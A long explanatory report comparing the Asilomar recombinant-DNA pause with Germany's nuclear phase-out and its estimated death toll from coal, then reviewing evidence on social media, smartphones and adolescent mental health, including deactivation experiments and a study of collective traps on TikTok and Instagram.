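Critics say the organisers of Asilomar got agreement by avoiding the hardest subjects. GMWatch (2025), a site that campaigns against genetically modified food, quotes the historian Charles Weiner, who complained that the meeting dealt with "the means, not the ends". The meeting excluded the genetic alteration of human beings and possible abuses of the research. Biosafety Now, which campaigns for tighter control of dangerous biological research, quotes the historian Susan Wright, who says the organisers had to exclude military, industrial and medical uses because the meeting's purpose was to support voluntary controls the NIH had already chosen. Cobb, a zoologist who has written a history of genetic engineering, criticises the omission of biological weapons.

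The public's fears went beyond the agenda. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, recalls that people worried about altering human evolution and causing irreversible environmental damage, as well as about new plagues. A conference on all of this would probably have ended without an agreement, because biologists can measure whether a bacterium survives in a rat's gut but cannot determine by measurement whether people should alter their descendants. The narrow agenda therefore made it possible to end the pause, but it settled only whether the laboratory work could be done safely. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that the conference's real legacy was the idea that scientists should govern themselves, rather than any particular rule.

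The scientists were also unusually easy to organise, because few laboratories could do the experiments and the letter's signatories included the people who had done the best-known one. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six historical cases that somewhat resembled AI development, Asilomar among them. It concluded that voluntary restraint is more likely when the field is small, the risk is vivid, respected scientists and journals support restraint, and the government looks ready to step in. Biologists in 1974 had nearly all of these advantages. They also had few commercial rivals, since the technique had no practical use yet.

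### Reactor accidents and public opinion

Nuclear power was already a large industry when people began to restrain it. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, American regulators stopped issuing operating licences for most of a year and tightened their safety rules. A reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded in 1986, and three reactors at Fukushima in Japan melted down after a tsunami in March 2011.

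American opinion of nuclear power changed less after the later accidents than one might expect. Bisconti Research (2026), which has polled on nuclear energy since 1983, found that support rose from about half of Americans that year to about three-quarters in May 2026. *Nuclear Energy and Public Opinion*, a collection of polls compiled by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, reports that support in the Bisconti series was about half in both the 1980s and the 1990s, which suggests that Chernobyl did no lasting damage to support. The series began too late to show the effect of Three Mile Island.

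Gallup, which has asked a similar question since 1994, finds lower support but also finds that Fukushima had a modest effect. In 2010, 62% of Americans favoured nuclear energy. A year after the accident 57% did, according to The Washington Times (2023). The low point came in 2016, the only year in which Gallup found a majority opposed, and by then Fukushima was five years in the past and gas was cheap. Gallup observed that support has generally risen and fallen with the price of oil. By March 2025 it had recovered to 61%, according to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.*

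Americans are less keen on a reactor near their own homes. In 2001, 34% favoured building one in their area and 63% opposed it. Gallup (2026) reports that the figures were 45% and 53% in March 2026. Local opposition can stop a plant that most of the country would accept.

In Germany the accidents changed policy much more. Protesters had opposed nuclear sites since the 1970s, and fallout from Chernobyl reached much of the country. A coalition that included the Green Party took office in 1998, banned new reactors and agreed to close the existing ones by 2022. Angela Merkel's government then extended the life of the newest reactors into the 2030s. Four days after the Fukushima accident began, her government took eight older reactors offline. About 250,000 people joined protests in the following weeks. By the end of May the government had decided to keep those eight closed and shut the other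 nine by 2022. The last three ran until April 2023.

### Deaths from nuclear power and coal

Coal has killed far more people than nuclear power per unit of electricity. Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* puts the rates at about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal and 0.03 for nuclear power. A terawatt-hour is roughly what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year, so a town of that size would have about 25 deaths a year if it ran on coal and one every 33 years if it ran on nuclear power.

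The nuclear figure includes the accidents. Our World in Data assumes that Chernobyl killed 433 people and Fukushima 2,314, and divides the total by all the nuclear electricity produced from 1965 to 2021:

(433 + 2,314) ÷ 96,876 terawatt-hours = 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour

Some estimates of the Chernobyl deaths are much higher, because nobody can tell which later cancers the radiation caused. Even if Chernobyl had killed 60,000 people, nuclear power's death rate would be only about 0.64, and coal would be nearly 40 times as deadly. The figure for coal is probably too low, since it comes from European power stations with good pollution controls and from older research on air pollution. It also leaves out deaths from climate change.

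People dislike nuclear accidents for reasons beyond the deaths they cause. By one estimate, Fukushima will cost $330–750 billion over forty years, most of which falls on Japanese society rather than on the company that owned the plant. A person might reasonably accept a slightly higher average risk to avoid a small chance of losing a whole region. To justify choosing coal over nuclear power, however, that preference would have to be strong enough to outweigh coal's much higher death rate.

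### What Germany's phase-out cost

To estimate the effect of closing the reactors, researchers had to work out which other power stations produced more electricity as a result. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) trained a machine-learning model on the hourly output of German power stations from 2015 to 2017. They used it to predict each station's output from electricity demand, the weather, fuel prices and which other stations were available. On data not used in training, the model explained 61% of the variation in hourly output and 93% in yearly output.

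They then ran the model twice for each hour from 2010 to 2017. The first run used actual conditions. In the second, they assumed that the closed reactors had kept running at about 80% of capacity, which left less demand for the other stations to meet. The difference between the two runs is the estimated effect of the phase-out. If a coal station produced 500 megawatt-hours in the first run and 350 in the second, for example, the phase-out accounted for 150.

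The closures removed an average of 53.2 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard-coal plants produced 28.5 terawatt-hours more, imports rose by 10.2 and gas plants produced 8.3 more. Jarvis and colleagues combined each plant's extra output with its emissions and with estimates of the harm pollution does in that part of Europe. They estimated about 1,100 additional deaths a year and a total cost of $12.2 billion, nearly three-quarters of which was the value they placed on the lost lives.

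The final version of Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha's paper, published in 2022 under the same title, gives a lower and wider range for the cost, €3–8 billion a year, still mostly from air pollution deaths. The figure of 1,100 deaths comes from the earlier version, so it may be too high. When the researchers used air monitor readings instead of reported emissions, their estimate of the cost of the deaths fell by about half, but that method counted only people living within 20 kilometres of a power station. Multiplying the extra electricity from hard coal and gas by Our World in Data's death rates gives about 730 deaths a year, excluding any from brown coal or imports. The true number is probably in the hundreds or low thousands a year.

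Other estimates of the total vary widely. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, a 2025 preprint, puts it at 5,800 avoidable deaths. WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), a report by a group that campaigns for nuclear power, puts it at 24,000 by March 2026.

Wind, solar and other renewable sources grew by more than enough to replace the lost nuclear power, as defenders of the phase-out point out, but the environmental news site Grist notes that the same wind turbines and solar panels would have replaced coal if the reactors had kept running. The phase-out may have encouraged Germany to build renewables faster, but when Jarvis and colleagues allowed for that, their estimate of the yearly cost fell only from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion. Mark Delucchi, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Grist that everyone already knew coal was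 worse than nuclear power. He thought it more important to ask how much nuclear power the world should have once it stops burning fossil fuels, which the German figures do not show.

The phase-out also made a nuclear accident less likely. Jarvis and colleagues calculated how likely a disaster would have to be for that benefit to justify the cost. At $12 billion a year, the phase-out would cost about $250 billion over 21 years. If a disaster like Fukushima costs $750 billion, the chance of one in Germany during that time would have to be about one in three. With the lower costs in the published version, the chance would have to be between 10% and 25%. Jarvis and colleagues also cite an estimate that the world has an even chance of such an accident every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors, so if they were as risky as the average, its chance over 21 years would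 be about 1% at most.

In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans nevertheless supported the phase-out. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) suggests that people can easily picture a nuclear accident, especially if they remember Chernobyl, but can rarely trace a death from air pollution to a particular power station. The danger of leaded petrol was hard to see for a similar reason, but in Germany the unnoticed harm came from a policy meant to protect people.

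### Public opposition or construction cost

Andreessen blames opposition for the slow growth of nuclear power, but reactors have also been very expensive to build. American utilities were cancelling orders before the Three Mile Island accident, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had forecast and interest rates had risen. From 2004 to 2015, more Americans favoured nuclear energy than opposed it, yet construction started on only four reactors, all in 2013. The builders abandoned the two in South Carolina in 2017 after costs rose sharply, and finished the two in Georgia years late and far over budget.

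Supporters of nuclear power reply that opposition caused much of the expense. Frightened voters demand stricter rules, and lawsuits and design changes delay construction while the owner pays interest. A company that has borrowed $5 billion at 8% pays $400 million in interest for every year that its finished reactor waits for permission to start. Some of the stricter rules made reactors safer, so not all of the expense was wasted. The two explanations overlap too much for anyone to divide the blame exactly.

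The effects of opposition and construction cost are easier to separate in Germany, because its reactors were already built. Running one cost about $10 per megawatt-hour, while the average wholesale price of electricity was about $71 in 2010 and $42 in 2017. Keeping the reactors open longer would have required investing roughly €500 million in each. The closures reduced the operating profits of nuclear plants by $1.6 billion a year, so the investment in the ten reactors that closed by 2017 would have paid for itself in about four years, not counting a planned tax on nuclear fuel. The owners opposed the phase-out, although higher profits at their coal plants offset some of their losses. Opposition to nuclear power therefore closed working reactors in Germany, while construction cost is the better explanation for most of the reactors that Americans never finished.

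### Why one slowdown ended well

The biologists' pause and the German phase-out differed in almost every respect that affects how a slowdown turns out:

| | Recombinant DNA | German nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it | The leading researchers | Protesters, voters and the Green Party |
| What it was meant to find out | Which experiments were dangerous and how to contain them | Nothing that would have led to the reactors reopening |
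| How it could end | A conference within months, then rules that changed with the evidence | The reactors had closing dates, but the ban had no end |
| What people used meanwhile | Other experiments, and insulin from animals | Coal, gas and imported electricity |
| Cost | Seven months for most work, perhaps two years for some | €3–8 billion a year, mostly from deaths |

Strictly speaking, the biologists adopted a pause followed by a slowdown, while Germany adopted a ban. If most German voters had simply decided that they did not want reactors, it would be unfair to criticise their government for failing to answer a scientific question. But the government began with something like a pause when it took the eight reactors offline for testing. It could have set a safety standard and let any reactor that met it restart. American officials took this approach with polio vaccine in 1955.

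The biologists benefited greatly from having a question that experiments could answer. They could test how well weakened bacteria survived and use each result to decide whether to loosen or tighten a rule. Reactor accidents are so rare that several years without one reveal very little about safety, so German officials would have had to rely more on inspections and engineering calculations. The biologists were also lucky that their early experiments didn't produce a dangerous microbe. If they had, the pause might have lasted many years and done much more harm, however well the biologists had planned it.

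The researchers who asked for the pause knew which experiments to stop, and they had a strong reason to find a way to resume them. That reason also made them poor judges of whether the work should continue at all, so the critics of Asilomar wanted other people involved in the decision. German voters had a better claim to decide what risks their country should accept, but few of them noticed the harm they suffered from giving up nuclear power.

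The two slowdowns differed most in what people did instead. While biologists waited, they did other, mostly harmless experiments. Germany gave up nuclear power, which killed very few people, while it still relied on coal, which killed many. The government could have closed the coal stations first and kept the reactors running while it built more wind and solar power. This would have prolonged a small risk of a nuclear accident for perhaps ten or twenty years, but it would probably have saved thousands of lives.

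## Whether social media and smartphones did harm

Researchers still disagree about whether social media has damaged teenagers' mental health. Platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok let people post messages and pictures and follow one another, and most now use software to choose what each person sees. Social media spread on computers from 2004 and on smartphones in the early 2010s. In experiments, adults who gave up social media became slightly happier on average. The largest of these experiments did not include children, who are the main subject of the dispute.

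### Haidt's explanation

In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), Jonathan Haidt blames smartphones and social media for much of the decline in adolescents' mental health since the early 2010s. He argues that between 2010 and 2015, children went from playing with friends to looking at screens. By his figures, preteens now spend about 40 hours of their free time on screens each week, and teenagers spend close to 50.

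The decline in young people's mental health is well documented in the United States. The number of Americans aged 18 to 23 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83% between 2008 and 2018, according to Braghieri, Levy and Makarin's *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022). Suicides also rose, so a greater willingness to talk about depression does not fully explain the increase. Haidt and Rausch report in *Social media is harming adolescents* (2026) that the life satisfaction of 15-year-olds fell in 40 of 47 countries and territories between 2015 and 2018 and clearly rose only in South Korea.

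*The Great Rewiring Begins*, from Minnesota State University, Mankato, summarises four ways in which Haidt proposes that phones do harm. Screens replace time with friends, so children get less practice at dealing with other people. Alerts and blue light delay sleep. Hundreds of notifications a day break up a teenager's attention. App designers build in small rewards that make people check their phones compulsively.

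The decline in time spent with friends only partly matches the spread of smartphones. The share of American 12th graders who met their friends almost every day dropped sharply after 2009, when few teenagers had smartphones. Among people aged 15 to 24, time with friends was already falling before 2009 and fell faster after 2013, so phones may have sped up a change that had other causes.

### Small correlations and reverse causation

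Candice Odgers, a psychologist who has studied adolescents for twenty years, reviewed Haidt's book for *Nature*. In *The great rewiring* (2024), she wrote that hundreds of researchers had looked for the large effects Haidt describes and had found "a mix of no, small and mixed associations". In one of the best-known studies, published in 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the differences in their well-being.

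Haidt and Rausch object that such averages count watching television as digital technology and combine boys with girls, who may react differently. Other researchers reanalyzed the same surveys, looking only at social media use and at anxiety and depression among girls, and found much larger associations. In a British study of 10,904 14-year-olds, those who used social media for five or more hours a day were about twice as likely to have symptoms of depression as those who used it for less than an hour.

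A small correlation is compatible with a doubled risk. Depression has many causes, and most teenagers are neither very light nor very heavy users, so differences in social media use can explain little of the variation in depression among teenagers even if the heaviest users are much worse off. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* observes that researchers often find correlations of similar size and disagree mainly about how to interpret them.

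Reverse causation is a harder problem, since depression may cause heavy use if depressed teenagers stay at home and scroll. Odgers thinks that when studies following people over time find a link, it runs in this direction. Haidt and Rausch cite several in which heavy use came first. In one study of 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15, heavy use predicted later symptoms of anxiety and depression, and in a large study of brain development, increases in use came before increases in depression. Haidt and Rausch acknowledge that some studies find effects in both directions.

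Even if heavy use comes first, it may not be the cause. A child whose parents are separating might spend more time online in March and become depressed in June because of the separation. Researchers can adjust only for the troubles their survey records, and no survey records them all.

### Uneven trends across countries

If social media alone made young people unhappy, they should have become unhappier wherever they used it heavily. But Odgers cites an analysis of 72 countries that found no consistent link between the spread of social media and well-being. Lebedíková, Tkaczyk and colleagues (2024) accuse Haidt of cherry-picking by giving prominence to studies that support his thesis and omitting or playing down others.

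Helliwell, Layard and colleagues' *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026), the most recent international evidence, compares how people rate their own lives. Young people use social media about equally in most of the world, but people under 25 became less happy, both in absolute terms and relative to older adults, only in Western Europe and in the group of the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In those four countries, their average rating fell by almost one point on a scale from 0 to 10, according to IISD (2026). The Wellbeing Research Centre at Oxford, which publishes the report, found that people under 25 were happier in 2023–2025 than in 2006–2010 in 85 of 136 countries.

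This seems to conflict with the fall in life satisfaction that Haidt and Rausch report in 40 of 47 countries. But their figure covers only 15-year-olds over three years, while the other covers everybody under 25 over nearly two decades. They could both be right if the fall came in the middle of a longer rise.

Social media is used everywhere, so it cannot by itself explain a decline in youth well-being that happened only in some places, but it could do more damage where something else has made young people vulnerable. In Western Europe, 15-year-old girls who used social media for more than seven hours a day rated their lives almost a point lower than those who used it for less than one hour, about twice the gap for girls elsewhere. For boys, the gap was nearly half a point in Western Europe and close to zero elsewhere. Helliwell and colleagues calculate that these differences are too small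 to account for the large falls in youth well-being. Among girls in Britain and Ireland, moving from a weak to a strong sense of belonging at school was associated with four times the gain in life satisfaction of moving from high to low social media use.

The kind of platform also matters. In Latin America, where young people combine heavy use with high well-being, use of platforms designed for keeping in touch was associated with greater happiness, while heavy use of algorithm-driven platforms tended to be associated with less. Light use may be harmless or even beneficial. According to the Wellbeing Research Centre, young people who used social media for less than an hour a day reported higher well-being than those who did not use it at all. All these comparisons have the weakness Odgers describes, since happy teenagers might choose to scroll less.

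### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Researchers can avoid much of this problem with a natural experiment. Facebook began at Harvard in February 2004 and opened to other colleges in stages, partly because it had too few servers to admit everyone at once. Students needed a college email address to join, so they had to wait until Facebook opened to their college. Braghieri and colleagues collected the dates when Facebook reached 775 colleges and combined them with more than 430,000 responses to a student health survey between 2000 and 2008.

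The researchers compared changes in mental health at colleges that had Facebook with changes over the same period at colleges that did not yet have it. Suppose that depression rose from 25% to 28% of students at the first group of colleges and from 25% to 26% at the second. A one-point rise occurred even without Facebook, so Facebook would account for the other two points at the first group. The method works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without Facebook. That was uncertain because Facebook opened first at more selective colleges, whose students already had worse mental health. The researchers therefore checked whether mental health trends in the two groups differed before Facebook arrived, and repeated the analysis allowing for different trends.

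Facebook's arrival worsened students' scores on an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the scores varied between students). That is about 22% of the effect that losing a job usually has on mental health, and is equivalent to raising the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%. The effect grew the longer students had access.

Envy is a likely reason for the harm, which was greatest among students who might think that others were having a better time, such as those who lived off campus or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority. Students also came to believe that their classmates drank more. There was no significant evidence that time lost to the internet caused the harm.

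This is some of the best evidence that social media can damage mental health, but it concerns an early version of Facebook that no longer exists. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out that the site had no feed of posts or general photo sharing. The students were also older than the teenagers in Haidt's argument, and they used Facebook on computers, since the first iPhone came out in 2007. If anything, the study shows that social media could do harm without smartphones.

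Economists have used the spread of fast home internet in a similar way. Haidt and Rausch list studies from Germany, Italy, Spain, England and the United States that found worse mental health after it arrived, especially among young women. But fast internet also brought films, games and online shopping, so these studies cannot isolate the effect of social media. One American study covering 2000 to 2008 found that broadband improved health and reduced suicides, apparently by helping local economies.

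### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

An experiment can test a current platform directly. Hunt Allcott and three other economists recruited Americans who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day and were willing to give it up for four weeks for $102 or less. They randomly assigned 1,661 of these people either to be paid to leave or to keep using it. The results, published in 2020, showed that leaving improved well-being by about 0.09 standard deviations. Those who left spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone. They also knew less about the news afterwards.

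Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, report a much larger experiment carried out with Meta, which owns both platforms. It included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults. Shortly before the 2020 election, the researchers offered a random 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. They paid the rest $25 to stay off for the first week, so that everybody would feel part of the same study. Afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks.

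Leaving Facebook improved these feelings by 0.060 SD and leaving Instagram by 0.041 SD. The Instagram result was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. For comparison, psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve well-being by an average of 0.27 SD.

The averages hide differences between groups that might matter a great deal. Women aged 18 to 24 gained 0.111 standard deviations from leaving Instagram, more than twice as much as any other group. Leaving Facebook helped people over 35 more than younger people. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, and comparing many groups can produce a striking result by chance. But the finding for young women matches what people already feared about Instagram.

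The experiment probably understates the difference between using social media and not using it. People who left Instagram spent 20 minutes less a day on it and replaced all of that time with other apps, including TikTok and Snapchat. Those who left Facebook replaced about three-quarters of the time they saved with other apps. The Instagram result therefore reflects the effect of swapping Instagram for its competitors rather than for time offline. Fewer than 1% of the people invited completed the experiment, so the results may not apply to other people.

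Meta also ran a small experiment of its own. Documents from a lawsuit show that people who left Facebook for a week in 2020 reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Haidt and Rausch say Meta then called off further work and dismissed the findings as "tainted" by media coverage of the company.

### Two weeks without mobile internet

These experiments did not test the effects of smartphones themselves. In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) asked 467 people to install an app that blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and use the internet on a computer. Half began at once, and the rest started two weeks later. Their average age was 32, according to McCombs School of Business' *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone*.

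Daily phone use in the first group fell from 314 minutes to 161. When the researchers pooled the two groups, they found that well-being improved by 0.45 standard deviations, mental health by 0.56 and the ability to concentrate by 0.23. People slept slightly longer and spent more time exercising, being outdoors and seeing other people. The second group did not improve while it was still waiting. These results support Haidt's view that constant internet access displaces healthier activities, at least for adults.

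The effects look about ten times as large as those in the Facebook experiment, but the two sets of figures use different units. Castelo and colleagues divided the average change by the spread of people's changes, whereas Allcott and colleagues divided it by the spread between people. Someone's score usually varies less over two weeks than scores vary from person to person, so the first method tends to give a bigger number. For example, if scores before and after correlated at 0.8, an effect of 0.45 by the first method would be about 0.28 by the second. Text messages asking people how they felt provide a better comparison. During the first two weeks, the group without mobile internet rated its mood at 6.62 out of 10 and the waiting group at 6.02, a difference of 0.33 SD.

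That is still a substantial effect, but expectations may explain part of it, because participants knew that they were blocking the internet and presumably expected to feel better. Only 119 of the 467 kept the block on for at least ten of the 14 days, yet the gain in well-being was almost as large among everyone who finished the study (0.45) as among those 119 (0.50). A partial block may have worked nearly as well as a full one, or joining the study may have made people feel better regardless of what they did with their phones.

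Castelo and colleagues also report that 91% of participants improved on at least one of the three outcomes. This is less impressive than it sounds, because 87.5% would do so by chance if each outcome were as likely to get better as worse and the three were unrelated. The researchers compare the effect on depression favourably with that of antidepressants, but warn that their volunteers were quite different from patients. Drug trials also compare a medicine with a placebo, and there is no placebo for losing internet access.

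Giving up the phone entirely may be unnecessary. In an earlier German experiment, people who cut their phone use by an hour a day felt better four months later than those who had given up their phones for a week.

### Small effects on many people

An effect of 0.05 to 0.1 SD would be hard for one person to notice. In the Facebook and Instagram experiments, the average effect was about the same as 3.8% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes", with no change in anyone else's answer. But such an effect adds up across a whole country, as the IQ points lost to lead did. The table is based on a hypothetical harm that affects all 43 million Americans aged 10 to 19 equally, and a level of distress that 10% of them would have passed without it.

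| Size of the harm | A person in the middle becomes worse off than | Share past the level of distress | Additional young people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 SD | 52% of the original group | 10.9% | 390,000 |
| 0.1 SD | 54% | 11.9% | 800,000 |
| 0.2 SD | 58% | 14.0% | 1.7 million |

The calculation assumes that distress follows a bell curve, and nobody has measured these effects in a large experiment on children. But the calculation does explain how Odgers can call the effects small while Haidt calls them a disaster.

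The harm is also unlikely to be spread equally. An average of 0.1 SD could mean that everyone is harmed a little, or that one person in five is harmed by 0.5 SD and the rest not at all. In the second case, an affected teenager who had been in the middle of the group would become worse off than 69% of it, which parents would probably notice. A measure aimed at the vulnerable fifth might then do nearly as much good as one that covered everyone.

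### What happens when everyone joins

Experiments that pay individuals to leave a platform cannot measure what it does to a whole group of friends. Suppose a class of 30 arranges its parties on Instagram. A girl who leaves alone misses the invitations and may feel worse. If all 30 left, they would arrange parties some other way, and she might feel better. An experiment in which only she left would find that Instagram was good for her.

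The harm can also reach people who never open an account. If their friends stay in and scroll, they have fewer people to go out with. An experiment comparing people who quit social media with people who stay on it would miss this externality, because both groups would still be surrounded by people on their phones. Many American college students seem aware of the problem, since they say they would prefer a world where nobody had Instagram or TikTok.

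Some evidence suggests that social media does more harm when more of a person's peers use it. A chapter of the *World Happiness Report* on 30 European countries finds that internet use is associated with higher well-being when few of a person's peers use social media, and with lower well-being as more of them do. The Facebook study also helps test for group effects, because whole campuses joined within days and its estimate includes students who did not join. That estimate, 0.085 SD, is hardly bigger than those from experiments on individuals, so it gives no sign that group effects multiply the harm. The comparison is rough, though, because early Facebook was so different from today's platforms. Brief experiments on adults would also miss any lasting effect of spending several years of puberty online.

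### Disputes over the combined evidence

A 2022 meta-analysis by Jeff Hancock and colleagues combined the results of 226 studies and found practically no correlation (0.01) between social media use and overall well-being. But overall well-being included feeling connected to other people, which social media may improve. As Haidt and Rausch point out, the correlations for depression (0.13) and anxiety (0.18) were larger. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences between people that it accounts for, so social media use accounts for about 2% of the differences in depression and 3% of those in anxiety.

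Researchers also disagree about the experiments. Chris Ferguson combined 27 of them and found that using less social media produced an average improvement of 0.088 SD, but the margin of error included zero. Critics divided Ferguson's studies by length and found that breaks of less than a week made people feel worse, by 0.175 SD, while longer ones made them feel better, by 0.156 SD. This makes sense if people miss their apps for a few days and then recover. But researchers who choose how to divide studies after seeing the results can usually find a split that supports their view.

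A later meta-analysis of 32 experiments found larger improvements of 0.19 SD in depression, 0.28 in anxiety and 0.22 in well-being. Haidt and Rausch used the 0.22 figure to estimate that two weeks of reduced use could cut clinical depression among young adults by about a third. With an effect of 0.05 SD, close to what Allcott and colleagues found, the same calculation gives a cut of only 9%. The 32 experiments had 5,544 participants in total, less than a sixth as many as the single experiment by Allcott and colleagues. Results from small studies are more often exaggerated, partly because researchers are less likely to publish disappointing ones, so the lower estimate deserves more weight for adults. It may be too low for distressed young people, who have more to gain. In one trial, 220 distressed people aged 17 to 25 either reduced their use to an hour a day or carried on as before. Those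 who cut down became less depressed and anxious.

Experts agree on less than either side of the debate claims. In 2025 Valerio Capraro led a study in which more than 120 researchers from 11 disciplines assessed 26 claims about phones, social media and adolescents. Over nine in ten accepted that adolescents' mental health had declined in several Western countries, and that heavy use was associated with attention problems and signs of addiction. The researchers saw only limited evidence that phones deprive children of social contact, the first of Haidt's mechanisms.

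Official reviews don't help much in choosing between the two sides. For the *World Happiness Report*, Przybylski and a co-author examined three prominent reports on social media and adolescents and found that less than 1% of the reports' sources overlapped. The *World Happiness Report*'s editors concluded that heavy use was "an important part of the explanation" for young people's declining well-being in some countries, but not the whole explanation.

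### The benefits

Teenagers report more good than harm from social media. In a Pew survey of American teenagers, 74% said that it made them feel more connected to their friends' lives, 63% that it gave them somewhere to be creative, and 52% that it made them feel accepted or supported in hard times, while 25% of girls and 14% of boys said that it hurt their mental health. Haidt and Rausch answer that many teenagers would report benefits from alcohol too. That is a fair reply if the only question is whether a product is safe, but judging its net benefit requires counting the benefits as well as the harms.

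Some of the gains depend on what people do online. Among 15-year-olds in 47 countries, using the internet for communication, news, learning or making things was linked to higher life satisfaction, except at very high levels of use. Social media, gaming and browsing for fun were linked to lower satisfaction. A mood index may barely capture some benefits, such as a migrant worker being able to talk to distant children every evening.

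The largest economic benefits are in poorer countries, and many came from phones that were not smartphones. Kenya's M-Pesa service, which began in 2007, lets people without a bank account send money by text message from even the most basic phone. Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated in 2016 that it had lifted 194,000 Kenyan households, about 2% of the total, out of poverty. Mobile internet has also helped, again without requiring endless video feeds. In Nigeria, Kalvin Bahia and colleagues found that households spent more and were less likely to be poor after coverage reached their area, mainly because more people, especially women, found work.

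### Adults and adolescents

Social media probably harms the average adult user's mood a little, though older people may benefit from the internet as a whole. The *World Happiness Report* estimates the internet's effect on Europeans as slightly positive for baby boomers, close to zero for the generation after them and strongly negative for those born since the late 1990s. Social media may also have effects beyond mood, as Braghieri and colleagues cite research linking its spread to more political protest and more hate crimes. But nothing in the experiments suggests that Facebook has made most adults' lives much worse.

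Smartphones are more useful to adults than social media is, but they may also do more harm. Blocking mobile internet produced larger effects than giving up social media, though the results come from a small group of volunteers who were willing to try it. People who were constantly online benefited from a break, but they kept their calls, texts and computers, and many would have missed maps and mobile payments if the block had been permanent. The harm seems to come from having everything available all the time, which people can reduce without giving up the device, much as refiners could take the lead out of petrol.

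The case against social media is strongest for adolescents, and it includes specific harms as well as average effects. In 2022, Snapchat was receiving about 10,000 reports a month of sextortion, in which criminals blackmail people over sexual images. In an internal Instagram survey, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on the platform in the past week. Some bullying and harassment would have happened offline anyway, but social media made it easier for strangers on other continents to reach children at home. Haidt and Rausch say they know of no researcher who disputes that millions of adolescents suffer such harms. Odgers, who rejects their account of the mental health crisis, agrees that the platforms need considerable reform.

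It is much less certain that social media caused the decline in adolescents' mental health. Braghieri and colleagues calculated that Facebook's arrival could explain about 24% of the increase in severe depression among American college students over two decades, but only under what they call "relatively strong assumptions". There is no equally good estimate for younger teenagers. Heavy use probably harms some of them, particularly girls in Western Europe and English-speaking countries, and probably contributed to the decline there, but nobody can yet say with confidence by how much.

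Smartphones are the hardest to judge for this age group because most teenagers got a phone and joined social media at about the same time. Even without social media, a phone can keep a child awake or distracted, but it can also help them arrange a lift home or talk to a grandparent. Only an experiment that gave some teenagers phones without social media could separate the effects of the two.

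## Why users did not stop by themselves, and the restrictions that followed

About 5.24 billion people used social media in late 2025, typically for more than two hours a day, according to Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues' *Product market traps in social media* (2026). People can keep using a product that makes their lives worse if they use it mainly because everyone around them does. This is an exception to what economists call the argument from revealed preference, which defenders of the platforms can use to argue that people would stop if social media made their lives worse. The argument is usually a good one, since someone who buys coffee every morning presumably prefers the coffee to the money. But people who use a product mainly because others do may need a school or a government to get them all to stop together, and schools and governments did not try until most teenagers already had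 phones and accounts.

### The price of leaving alone

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured this pressure in an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students in the summer of 2023. They asked TikTok and Instagram users to put a price on switching off their accounts for four weeks in three situations. In the first, everyone else at their university carried on as usual. In the second, the researchers would also offer the other participating students money to leave. In the third, the student could either demand a payment or give up money to have all the participants' accounts switched off, including their own.

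The students had a reason to answer honestly. A computer would pick an offer at random. If a selected student's price was below the offer, the student would leave and receive the whole offer. A student who would leave for $50 but asked for $80 would miss a good deal if the computer offered $70.

| Average answer, for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
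| Payment needed to leave if others are also asked to | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

An earlier version of the paper (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) had a smaller final sample. Its main TikTok figures were $59 and $28, which show the same pattern.

The TikTok figures describe a collective trap, in which people use a product because others do, though many would prefer that nobody had it. When everyone uses TikTok, the average user is $24 worse off than on a campus without it. A user who left alone would lose another $55 and be $79 worse off, so staying is the sensible choice. The loss would disappear only if everyone left together. For 100 such users over four weeks, the usual way of measuring a product's value would show a benefit of $5,500, even though the students were $2,400 worse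 off in total than on a campus without TikTok.

People who never joined lose as well. Among students who did not use TikTok, 83% would have paid to have it switched off on their campus. Including them raises the average amount students would have paid from $24 to $43, which implies an average of about $64 among non-users alone.

The researchers also asked users why they stayed on a platform they wanted switched off. The most common answer was fear of missing out, which 76% of the Instagram users and 40% of the TikTok users gave as their main reason. Others mentioned entertainment, information or addiction.

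In the researchers' model, the first people to join a platform usually like it for its own sake. As more people join, those who stay off it miss more, until even someone who wishes the platform did not exist is better off joining. The share of trapped users therefore grows as the platform spreads, and a product that was good for its early users might be bad for the far larger number who join later. The experiment cannot confirm this history, because it measured opinion only once, long after both platforms had become popular.

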